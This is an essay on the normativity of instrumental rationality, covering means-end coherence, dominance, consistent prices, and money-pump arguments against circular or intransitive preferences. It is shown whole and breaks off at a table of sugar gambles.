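We can describe a fault without showing that anyone has reason to avoid it. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, so offering the left is incorrect, but this does not settle whether anyone has reason to follow the convention. Broome asks whether we have reason to do what rationality requires. He calls his earlier claim that people "ought" to be means-end coherent careless, because he knows of no convincing argument that we always have such a reason, or that we do not. Two years later, in *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) again found no satisfactory argument that we do.

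Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are also ends we are required to have. Many philosophers think that practical reason clearly includes the first requirement, and doubt only whether it includes any others. But if a person's end is simply whatever they want most, and their actions show what that is, then a smoker who has resolved to stop but buys a packet has only shown that she wanted to smoke more than she wanted to stop. On this view nobody could fail to pursue their ends, so the requirement to take the means to them could not guide anyone. To criticise the smoker, we must give her resolution some authority that her craving lacks. Korsgaard thinks that this authority, like that of morality, comes from the agent's autonomy.

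The best reply is that intentions differ from cravings, even when nothing requires us to have those intentions. Someone who intends to stop smoking has settled the question for now, makes other plans on that basis, and tracks her progress. She can do all this and still fail to intend a step she believes necessary, so she can violate the principle. Raz adds that people who fail to take the means to their ends are irrational in the same way whether those ends are good or evil. That would be hard to explain if their fault were failing to respect a worthwhile end. The reply shows that we can identify incoherence without first deciding which ends are required, but Korsgaard can still ask why incoherence matters.

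Some philosophers use the instrumental principle against the view that all norms depend on desires. They argue that "take the means to your ends" does not depend on any desire, and that once we accept one such norm we have no principled ground for excluding others, such as moral ones. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) doubts that there is any such instrumental norm. Agents would have to be able to violate it, and we would have to be able to reasonably expect them to follow it. He argues that no interpretation meets both conditions. If intending an end included intending the necessary means, for example, nobody could violate the norm. The smoker who seems to violate it may have lost her resolution without noticing. But some people are torn, neither fully willing to abandon an end nor willing to pursue it, and they do seem to be incoherent.

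Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, traces the fault to the person's beliefs. If the smoker intends to stop, she must believe that stopping is possible. She also believes that it is possible only if she intends to give up buying cigarettes. If she is minimally self-aware, she believes that she has no such intention. These beliefs conflict, so her failure would be partly epistemic. Raz accepts that such a conflict may exist but doubts that it explains what is wrong. A false belief that something is possible usually does harm by making people waste effort on it, and the smoker is making no effort.

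Raz himself holds that there is no distinct instrumental norm. Our reasons to take means come from the value of what they lead to, whether or not it is our end. He imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and does not have feeding her two-year-old as an end. She still has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food. A would-be murderer, by contrast, has no reason to buy poison. Yet Raz agrees that something is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer first, and says that she never intends to make one. He calls this an "executive defect". Her ability to act on what she takes to be reasons is not working properly, which is also true of people who dither or keep changing their minds. She has this defect even if she is better off without the car.

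This is a plausible account of what is wrong with the car buyer, but it still relies on an instrumental norm. We need some standard of proper functioning to say that her abilities have failed, and the standard she fails to meet is to intend the means she believes necessary to her end. Broome notes that Raz accepts this requirement or something like it, and says it has to count as instrumental. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, adds that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of broader worries about coherence. Raz holds that there is no reason to avoid contradictory beliefs as such. If he is right, instrumental norms are no worse off than norms of consistent belief.

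Niko Kolodny has pressed these broader worries by asking what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. Even if it is useful to be usually coherent, that would not give the smoker a reason to be coherent today. Kolodny doubts that even the general disposition is useful, because people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the smoker would if she dropped a resolution she had good reason to keep. He thinks that coherence only seems to have authority. In his view, when we tell people that they are incoherent, we are pointing out that, by their own judgment, they have reason to change a particular attitude.

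The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that is difficult for this explanation. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary to carry it out. She has acted against her own judgment, but she is no longer means-end incoherent, and her judgment about her reasons cannot explain why that fault is gone.

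A more direct reply to Kolodny is that incoherence is wasteful. Jonathan Way points out that intending an end uses up psychological resources, such as the attention needed to monitor progress. By the smoker's own beliefs, her resolution has no chance of success unless she also decides to stop buying cigarettes. She would do better to drop the resolution and save the effort, and perhaps better still to keep it and stop buying cigarettes. Either way, her present combination of attitudes is not the best available. This argument does not show that she ought to stop smoking or that she ought to give up trying.

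This explanation also doesn't assume any special reason to be coherent, only the ordinary reason not to waste effort, but it has exceptions. The smoker's idle resolution might please her husband enough to justify the effort, or she might not realise that she has failed to form the further intention. Kolodny may therefore be right that there is no reason to be coherent as such, even though incoherent people usually have a reason to change something.

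### What means-end coherence leaves open

Means-end coherence applies only when a person believes that a particular step is necessary. Suppose either nicotine patches or a clinic might help the smoker quit. Neither is necessary, so she can coherently refuse either one. Broome thinks that rationality also requires us to intend what we believe to be the best means to our ends, but then we need a way to decide which means is best.

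Suppose the patches cost $200 and give her a 20 per cent chance of stopping, while the clinic costs $1,000 and gives her a 35 per cent chance. The clinic costs $800 more and raises her chance by 15 percentage points. If she values chances in proportion to their size, as expected utility theory assumes, and each dollar matters equally to her, the clinic is the better choice only if stopping is worth more to her than 800 ÷ 0.15, or about $5,300. We can't tell from her intention to stop whether it is worth that much to her.

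We need the same kind of information when ends conflict. Suppose only the clinic would work, and the smoker also intends to take a holiday that she cannot afford if she pays for the clinic. She can make her intentions coherent by giving up either the holiday or the resolution. To choose between them, she has to consider how much each matters to her, but intentions do not have degrees of importance.

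The requirement also depends on what a person believes, and people are seldom certain. Someone may intend to arrive on time and believe that the only way to do so is to steal a neighbour's car. They refuse to steal it, but think there is a very small chance of getting there on time by bicycle. Some philosophers think that this person can rationally keep the intention. Others might say that the person can now only aim to arrive on time, not intend to. On either view, we still don't know how large the chance has to be before the bicycle is worth trying.

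Decision theorists try to fill these gaps by replacing ends with preferences of different strengths and beliefs with probabilities. Darwall treats their principles, like the means-end requirement, as constraints on how attitudes fit together. If murder has the highest expected utility given the ruler's preferences, it does not follow that he has any reason to commit it, because he could change his preferences instead.

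We can also use utilities and probabilities to work out whether Professor Procrastinate should accept the commission. Suppose a finished review has a utility of 10, declining has a utility of 0, and accepting without writing the review has a utility of −5, because the editor is left waiting. If the probability that he will write it is p, accepting has an expected utility of 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 1/3. If p is 0.1, the expected utility is −3.5 and he should decline. For a more reliable colleague whose p is 0.9, it is 8.5 and the colleague should accept, even though accepting is a necessary means to writing the review for both of them.

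## Dominated strategies and consistent rates of exchange

We needed utilities and a probability to advise Professor Procrastinate, but we can criticise some choices while knowing only one of a person's preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers outcome A to outcome B, and has one available strategy that is certain to bring about A and another that is certain to bring about B. Then the second strategy is worse than the first by the agent's own preferences. This holds whatever the outcomes are, so it applies to every goal that gives someone a preference between things they can bring about.

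### Three odd goals

Suppose someone's only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Swapping their house for a crate of paperclips is a good bargain by their own standard. But if they leave half a coil of wire unused when they could have bent it all into clips, they have chosen badly by that standard.

Someone who wants to be as poor as possible can still choose badly, for example by selling a coat they could have given away. But losing pennies, which was the buyer's mistake in the opening example, would not be a mistake for this person. As Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if you don't prefer to have more of it.

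Someone who is indifferent to everything escapes these constraints. None of their strategies is worse than any other, so they cannot choose well or badly. But the indifference has to be complete. If they mind toothache even slightly and can have a bad tooth treated, leaving it untreated is a worse strategy.

The preferred outcome must also be available. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes a person whose only basic desire is not to maximise expected utility. If they are certain of their own desires, arguably all their options always have the same expected utility, so they maximise it whatever they do and no strategy satisfies their desire.

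Examples in this field often use money because it is easy to count. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* notes that the penny paid for a slice of pizza can stand for the time and effort of changing slices. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers someone who sees no harm in a penny changing hands by pointing out that nobody else gains the time the buyer wasted. Gustafsson uses the general term *souring* for a version of an option that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A souring might have one fewer clip for the paperclip enthusiast, or one more penny for the person who wants to be poor.

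### Alice's fruit

Most people want several things and have to give up some of one to get more of another. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

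If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her strategy is therefore dominated if she wants more apples, however much she likes oranges.

Her exchange rates are also inconsistent. The first trade is worth making only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3. No fixed value meets all three conditions. If she had received 4 apples for an orange in each of the last two trades, a value of 4 would have fitted all her trades, and she would have ended up where she began.

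The argument assumes that Alice wants fruit. In the comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reader observes that her trades make sense if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7. Each of the three trades then improves the value of her holdings, from −23 to −21, −18 and finally −17. This Alice resembles the person who wants to be poor. If she could have thrown the fruit away, she still chose badly by keeping any of it. Another commenter imagines someone who takes two clean apples over three with worms in them. That person has not chosen badly, because they care about the worms as well as the number of apples.

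### When consistent prices exist

A theorem connects Alice's loss to her inconsistent rates. Suppose someone accepts several trades among several kinds of goods and wants more of each kind. We can write a trade as a list of numbers, positive for what the person receives and negative for what they give up, so that Alice's first trade is (−8, 2). Let t₁, …, tₖ be the trades. Then exactly one of the following is true:

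- There is a positive price for each kind of good such that no trade is a loss at those prices. In symbols, p · tⱼ ≥ 0 for every trade tⱼ, where p is the list of prices and p · tⱼ is the sum of each price multiplied by the change in that good.
- There are weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none of them negative, such that the combination λ₁t₁ + … + λₖtₖ leaves the person with less of at least one good and more of none.

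For Alice's three trades, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give (−3, 0), a loss of three apples.

This follows from a more general result in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023), which covers sixty special cases. The two statements cannot both be true because, at positive prices, ending up with less of something and more of nothing is a loss. But if no single trade is a loss at those prices, no combination of the trades with non-negative weights is a loss either.

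We can see why at least one must be true by plotting the trades on a graph, with the change in apples on the horizontal axis and the change in oranges on the vertical axis. Each trade is an arrow from the origin. The combinations of the trades form a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the pure losses fill the quarter of the graph below and to the left of the origin. If no combination is a pure loss, the wedge and the losses do not overlap, so we can draw a straight line through the origin with the wedge on or above it and every pure loss strictly below it. The slope of the line gives the prices. If Alice had given 2 apples for an orange and, on another occasion, an orange for 4 apples, a line that falls by one orange for every three apples would separate her trades from the losses. We could then say that an orange is worth 3 apples to her.

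With three kinds of goods the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Demuynck (2026), in *Farkas' lemma*, proves the fact that the argument needs, which is that if a convex set includes its own boundary, a hyperplane separates it from any point outside it. One such hyperplane cuts the segment between the outside point and the nearest point of the set halfway along, at right angles. If any point of the set lay on this hyperplane or on the outside point's side of it, the set would also contain the segment from the nearest point to that point. Moving a short way along that segment would bring us closer to the outside point, which is impossible because we started from the nearest point.

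We separate the trades from the losses by applying this result to the set of all differences between a combination of trades and a pure loss of one unit in total. This set is convex and includes its boundary, and it contains zero only if some combination of trades is a pure loss. The hyperplane that separates the set from zero gives the prices. The prices must all be positive, because losing one unit of any good and nothing else has to count as a loss.

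The weights in the second statement need not be equal, so there may be no prices that fit a person's trades even though the person has not yet suffered a pure loss. Suppose Alice makes only the first and third trades, and ends with 3 apples and 2 oranges. No prices fit, because an orange would have to be worth at least 4 apples and at most 3. But this is not a pure loss, since she has one more orange than she started with. If we give the third trade a weight of 2, the total becomes (−2, 0), which is a pure loss.

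Even so, she could have done better if she could have made part of a trade. By making half of the first trade and nothing else, she would have given 4 apples for 1 orange and ended with 4 apples and 2 oranges. The same method works whenever no set of prices fits all the trades. If a person cuts back each trade in proportion to its weight in the losing combination, they keep some of the goods that combination loses and give up nothing in return.

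Ellerman (2019) traces a result of this kind to the economist Augustin Cournot in 1838: a set of exchange rates comes from a single system of prices if and only if the rates multiply to one around every circle of trades that returns to the starting good. Suppose an orange exchanges for 4 apples and an apple for 2 plums, in either direction. For the rates to be consistent, an orange must exchange for 8 plums. If it exchanged for only 6, someone could trade 6 plums for an orange, the orange for 4 apples, and the apples for 8 plums.

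Making a certain profit from inconsistent prices in this way is called *arbitrage*. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) takes the most elementary axiom of rationality to be that people should not offer an outside observer a riskless profit. But the person who wants to be poor offers such a profit to everyone they meet without defeating any of their own aims. The axiom is more plausible for people who want money, and Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, link it to expected utility specifically for settings where money is available for measurement and exchange. The requirement to avoid dominated strategies also applies to people who don't want money.

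### A price per life

Many people object to putting prices on some of the things they care about. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator, Robert, who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

Suppose that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves and not at all about money, and that his options include these:

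| | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,300 |
| A liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each save three lives, he saves one person when he could have saved thirty with the same money. More generally, if he accepts one option and refuses another that costs less per life, he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second, provided he can divide the options freely. So if he is saving as many lives as possible, there must be some price per life below which he accepts every option and above which he refuses every option.

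Robert doesn't need to have this price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option over $600,000, and has none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. The price also doesn't measure how much he values a life. With a budget of $1,110,000 and only the three options in the table, he should buy all three, which implies a price of at least $1,000,000. With $1,000,000, he should buy the training and the machine and save 103 people, which implies a lower price. He cares about lives just as much in both cases, but with the smaller budget, spending a dollar on one patient means giving up more help for others.

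Robert also need not value all lives equally. If he thinks saving one child is as good as saving five elderly people, he can sensibly move money from a project that would save eight elderly people to one that would save two children, even though this saves six fewer people. But if he then gives up saving those two children to save four elderly people, the two moves together save four fewer elderly people and no more children. This is the same mistake as Alice's, and we can identify it without deciding how a child's life compares with an elderly person's.

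### Where one price does not fit

The argument for a single price per life assumes that the options can be divided. Suppose Robert has $100 million and could save 100,000 people for $200 million. That is only $2,000 per life, but he can't afford it and has to spend his money on options that cost more per life. Yudkowsky accepts that the simple rule fails in such cases. He suggests that Robert will still act like someone with a consistent price, who buys the best options he can afford.

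This isn't always true. Suppose Robert has $10 million left. One project would save 7 people for $6 million, and two others would each save 5 people for $5 million. He should fund the two smaller projects and save 10 people. But they cost $1 million per life, while the project he turns down costs about $857,000 per life, so no single price per life is consistent with both decisions. If he funded the project with the lowest cost per life first, he would save only 7 people, because the remaining $4 million wouldn't cover either of the others. The problem matters less when each option is small compared with the budget.

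Fixed prices also fail when the value of a thing depends on how much of it someone already has. Suppose Alice likes a mixture of fruit and ranks her holdings by the number of apples times the number of oranges. With 12 apples and 1 orange (12 × 1 = 12), she will give 4 apples for an orange, since 8 × 2 = 16. She will refuse to make the same trade again, since 4 × 3 = 12. With 2 apples and 8 oranges, she would give an orange for a single apple, since that raises the product from 16 to 21. No fixed price fits all of these choices, but no series of trades she accepts can leave her with her original holdings minus some fruit, because every trade she accepts raises the product. She has a consistent utility function over whole collections of fruit. The theorem's prices can at most describe the rates at which she trades near a particular holding.

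The theorem also covers only the trades that a person accepts. Someone who refuses every offer is consistent with any set of prices, even if they would love an orange and have just refused to give half an apple for one. We could learn more from a refusal if we assumed that anyone who refuses a trade would accept the reverse. But a person who can't compare apples with oranges may refuse both, and Elliott Thornley's criticism of Yudkowsky in *There are no coherence theorems* concerns such people.

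These limits matter for the larger thesis Yudkowsky introduces with the examples. He argues that we can describe people who do not waste what they want as maximising expected utility, with consistent utilities and probabilities. In his view, many theorems support this conclusion, and no rival theory has comparable support. He adds that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, and that his examples are intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, not proofs. The fruit and hospital examples support part of the thesis by showing how a purely qualitative aim, such as not wasting apples, can lead to numbers. But they don't show how to weigh uncertain outcomes.

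### Dominance across states

We could reject the torn umbrella without knowing how likely rain was, and the same reasoning works for some trades. Suppose an orange is worth 2 apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. Yudkowsky imagines that someone offers to toss a coin in exchange for one of your apples, and to give you an orange if it lands heads or three plums if it lands tails. You would get the equivalent of either 2 or 1.5 apples, and both are more than the one apple you gave up, so refusing is dominated.

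This kind of reasoning can mislead when our choices affect which state comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. He concludes that he should not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives figures for a similar student:

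| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. But studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study. It is a mistake to choose by comparing the options separately for passing and failing, because the probability of passing is 0.9 if the student studies and only 0.2 otherwise.

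Studying is worth the effort only because it raises the chance of passing so much. If the chance of passing with study is q, studying has an expected utility of q − 8(1 − q), which is greater than −0.6 only when q is more than about 0.82. If the student would have a 0.9 chance of passing either way, not studying would have an expected utility of 4.3 and the dominance argument would give the right answer.

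We can correct the reasoning by choosing states that the student doesn't affect. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the student would pass whether or not they studied, a 0.7 chance that they would pass only if they studied, and a 0.1 chance that they would fail in either case. These chances give the same probabilities of passing as before:

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
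|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying is now better in the middle column, so neither option dominates the other. The expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6.

To use dominance across states, then, we need states that are independent of the choice. It isn't enough that every combination of choice and state is possible, since the student could pass or fail with or without studying. Causal decision theorists require that the choice has no influence on the state, while evidential decision theorists require that it gives no evidence about the state. "Pass" and "fail" meet neither requirement, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. In cases such as Newcomb's problem, the states meet the first requirement but not the second.

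## Preferences that run in a circle

Circular preferences can come from rules that look sensible, so they are worth worrying about even if someone who pays three pennies to get A back may seem odd. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three. Where you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar, to keep your intake down. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there you prefer three because you have a sweet tooth. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

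Gustafsson, who gives this example, also mentions people who compare options on three criteria and prefer whichever is better on at least two. Suppose a tenant ranks three flats like this:

| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

A is better than B on rent and size, B is better than C on rent and location, and C is better than A on size and location. If the columns stood for three equal groups of voters, different majorities would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A democrat who always wants what most people want would then have circular preferences too.

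Dice can have the same effect. Suppose a red die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a blue die has 1, 6 and 8, and a green die has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each with probability 5/9. A gambler who prefers whichever of any two dice is more likely to win has circular preferences, although all three dice average 5.

None of these rules gives each option a score of its own. Taste matters to the coffee drinker only when they compare certain pairs of cups, and the tenant counts criteria without considering how much better one flat is than another. If the tenant gave each flat a score and preferred the higher one, their preferences could not form a cycle, because that would require A's score to be higher than itself.

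### Mr S and the department head

The classic money pump comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A department head offers Mr S a choice of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr S prefers the full post to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers the assistant post to the full post, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank.

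Davidson and colleagues first argue that these preferences make a rational choice impossible. They hold that a choice is rational only if the person prefers no other option to the one chosen, and whichever post Mr S takes, he prefers another. But he might only need a different rule for choosing among three options. Gustafsson describes a rule from Thomas Schwartz that excludes option X only if the person prefers some option Y to X and also prefers Y to everything they prefer X to. Under this rule, Mr S may take any of the three posts.

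The department head then notices that Mr S prefers the associate post to the assistant post and lets him have it for $25. For another $25, he lets Mr S exchange the associate post for the full one. But Mr S would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, so the department head offers to arrange that too. If Mr S pays again, he will have the post he started with and less money.

### Seeing the offers coming

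Mr S seems to treat each offer as if it were the last. Like the buyer in the opening example, he may lose only because he didn't know the others were coming. A convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows all the offers in advance.

The story fails this test. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, show why with a simplified version that has a single payment. Suppose Mr S already has the full post. The department head will offer to exchange it for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and then the associate post for the full post at a charge of $25. If Mr S refuses an offer, the dealing stops. Suppose also that he prefers the full post to the associate post even after paying $25, and the assistant post to the full post with or without the charge.

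Mr S can use *backward induction*, which means predicting his later choices and using those predictions to choose now. At the last offer, he would pay $25 to exchange the associate post for the full post. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full post less $25. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he would refuse the second offer. He therefore accepts only the first offer, pays nothing, and ends up with the assistant post, which he prefers to the full post he started with.

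When he makes a plan, he also needs to predict whether he will keep to it. He might aim for the associate post, which Schwartz's rule allows, and accept the first two offers to get it. When the third offer comes, he would prefer to pay $25 for the full post, which he can no longer have for free.

Rabinowicz found a way to exploit people who use backward induction. In his *repeated-offers* pump, a refusal doesn't end the dealing. There are three rounds, and if Mr S refuses an offer, the department head makes the same offer again in the next round. We can work out what Mr S will end up with from what he has and how many rounds are left:

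| He has | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full post | assistant | associate | full, less $25 |
| Assistant post | associate | full, less $25 | |
| Associate post | full, less $25 | | |

With one round left, he accepts any offer, since each gives him something he prefers. If he holds the assistant post with two rounds left, accepting the associate post leads to the full post less $25, and refusing leads to the associate post. He prefers the full post less $25, so he accepts. If he holds the full post with two rounds left, accepting leads to the associate post and refusing leads to the assistant post, so he also accepts. At the start, accepting therefore leads to the full post less $25, and refusing leads to the associate post. He accepts all three offers and pays $25 for the post he already had.

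Backward induction requires Mr S to predict what he would do after a mistake. If refusing the first offer is irrational, then after refusing it he would have reason to doubt his own judgment and might not choose rationally in later rounds. More than one prediction can also be self-supporting. Suppose Mr S expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would then choose badly and be left with the assistant post. He would do better to refuse and end up with the associate post. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, so his expectation requires only the assumption that he would choose badly after a mistake.

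### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem by making acceptance end the dealing. Mr S has the full post, and he knows that the department head will make these offers in order:

1. He can pay $25 and keep the full post.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange the full post for the associate post.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange the full post for the assistant post.

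If he refuses all three, he keeps the full post and his money.

We start with the last offer, which Mr S would accept because he prefers the assistant post to the full post. At the second offer he can therefore have the associate post by accepting or the assistant post by refusing. He prefers the associate post, so he would accept. At the first offer he can have the full post less $25 by accepting or the associate post by refusing. He prefers the full post even after paying, so he pays $25 to keep a post he could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

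Here we don't need to predict what Mr S would do after a mistake. We need to assume only that he stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as he has chosen rationally so far. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then Mr S is still rational, and still trusts himself, when the second offer comes.
2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then he would be rational at the third offer and take the assistant post. But he prefers the associate post, so he should have accepted the second offer. Refusing it is therefore not rational.
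3. So if he rationally refused the first offer, he would accept the second and get the associate post.
4. He can foresee this at the first offer, and he prefers the full post less $25. Refusing the first offer is therefore not rational after all.

This proof does not work for the repeated-offers pump. To show that refusing the first offer in that pump is irrational, we would have to know what Mr S would get by accepting it. But if we suppose that refusing is rational, accepting may be a mistake, and we cannot rely on him to choose well after a mistake.

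The Upfront Money Pump also works on longer cycles, because the department head can add an offer for each further option. He can also take more than $25. Suppose that Mr S would always pay one more cent for a post he prefers, however much he has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that goes round the three posts repeatedly, with the charge falling by a cent each time. By the same reasoning, Mr S accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep the full post. He would have to reason through about a hundred million offers to reach this conclusion, and few people would keep these preferences about job titles if the charges were so high, but the argument needs only the smaller loss.

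Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that doesn't use backward induction. Suppose someone has one unit each of A, B and C, and can exchange a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small payment, a unit of B for one of A. If they prefer to make each exchange regardless of whether they make the others, they will accept all three and end up with what they started with, minus the payment. The pump would not work on Mr S, because he can hold only one post. It also requires that a person's preferences for another unit don't depend on how many units they have, and that accepting one trade doesn't affect whether they accept the next.

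### Testing the premises

The case against Mr S's preferences relies on several premises besides the one about staying rational:

- For any two options, if he prefers one, he would still prefer it at some small cost.
- What it is rational for him to choose depends only on what he can still get.
- His preferences stay the same throughout.
- He knows all the offers in advance.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
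- If preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Someone could reject the premise about small costs by refusing to pay for any exchange. Gustafsson replies that a person who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. If the margin is worth less than a cent, the department head can ask for a small chance of losing a cent instead, and he will then sometimes gain and never lose. A person who puts saving money before everything else would refuse even that, but the department head could ask that person for time or effort. If Mr S would not accept the slightest loss of any kind to be a full rather than an associate professor, it is hard to see in what sense he prefers it.

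The premise about looking forward is more controversial. Mr S would lose nothing if he refused every offer. But at the third offer he would have to keep the full post when he prefers the assistant post and could have it for free. Some philosophers think resolute people, who keep to their plans, can rationally do this. If they are right, the pump fails, so the argument needs a separate defense of this premise.

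In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a different way to refuse. His *self-regulating* agents avoid, where they can, any choice that may lead to an outcome they would not have picked from all those available at the start. Mr S would never pick the full post less $25 when he could have the full post for free, so he would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson answers that the proof still applies to Mr S, who can foresee that refusing leads to the associate post. Gustafsson also describes a pump in which this kind of refusal doesn't help.

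Suppose Mr S has a lottery ticket that gives him an equal chance of each of the three posts. After the draw, the department head will offer to exchange the post he has won for the one he prefers to it, for $50. If he would accept whichever post he wins, he can expect to end up with the same one-in-three chance of each post and $50 less. So if the department head offers before the draw not to propose the exchange, for $25, he should agree. He would rather keep the ticket and pay nothing, but he would then have to refuse an exchange he wants. Paying $25 and paying $50 are both worse than keeping the ticket and paying nothing, so Ahmed's rule does not exclude either.

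People can also avoid the loss by changing their preferences. Paul Anand and Robert Nozick, among others, have objected that a rational person must be free to do this. Davidson and colleagues agree that Mr S's choices would not count against him if he had changed his mind about the full and assistant posts. But if he can avoid the loss only by giving up his circular preferences, that supports the criticism of them.

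Mr S may seem to do nothing wrong when he pays the $25, since he can't stop himself from accepting the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given Mr S's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they prevent Mr S from keeping the post for free.

Brian Hedden compares cases like this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Each player may be perfectly rational even though the pair does badly, and Mr S might likewise be rational at each time even though he does badly overall. But the two players do badly because they want different things. Mr S wants the same things at every offer and knows what he has already done, so a conflict of aims between his earlier and later selves can't explain why he does badly.

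The last premise matters most for instrumental rationality. Almost nobody will deal with a department head like this one, and a coffee drinker whom nobody exploits loses nothing by having circular preferences. Gustafsson thinks whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations they happen to meet, and he does not claim that avoiding cycles is useful. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that a person is irrational.

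I think the money pump shows a real weakness in the preferences, just as a lock is weak if a common key opens it, even if no burglar has tried. But whether the weakness is worth fixing depends on how likely anyone is to exploit it. Someone who likes their rule for choosing coffee, and will never face such offers, can admit the weakness and still ask what they would gain by giving up the rule.

### From no cycles to transitivity

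*Transitivity* is the axiom that if a person weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they weakly prefer X to Z. It requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Suppose a second coffee drinker cares only about taste. They are indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. They have no cycle of strict preferences. Yet they violate transitivity, because they weakly prefer one lump to two and two to three, but not one to three. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that psychologists have widely observed this pattern and often explain it by the limits of perception.

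The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on this person, because it requires a strict preference at each step. Davidson and colleagues argue that someone who thinks neighbouring options are equally good will trade each one for the next, and so end up with a worse option than they started with. But a person who is indifferent may refuse a trade as easily as accept it.

Gustafsson breaks the ties with small costs. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a penny and three lumps cost twopence. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, so they prefer to save the penny. For the same reason, they prefer two lumps for a penny to three for twopence. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and we can suppose they would rather pay twopence for three lumps than have one for free. They now have a cycle of strict preferences, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them.

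This assumes that if someone is indifferent between two things, adding a small cost to one makes them prefer the other. But a person might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar, even though they would rather have it for free. Calling this irrational would assume part of what we are trying to prove. Gustafsson replies that such a person's indifference works like a preferential gap, where someone has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either, and that a different money pump exploits it. His argument for transitivity therefore depends partly on his argument that rational people have no such gaps.

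He also has a method that doesn't use small costs. Suppose a spinner decides how much sugar the drinker gets:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

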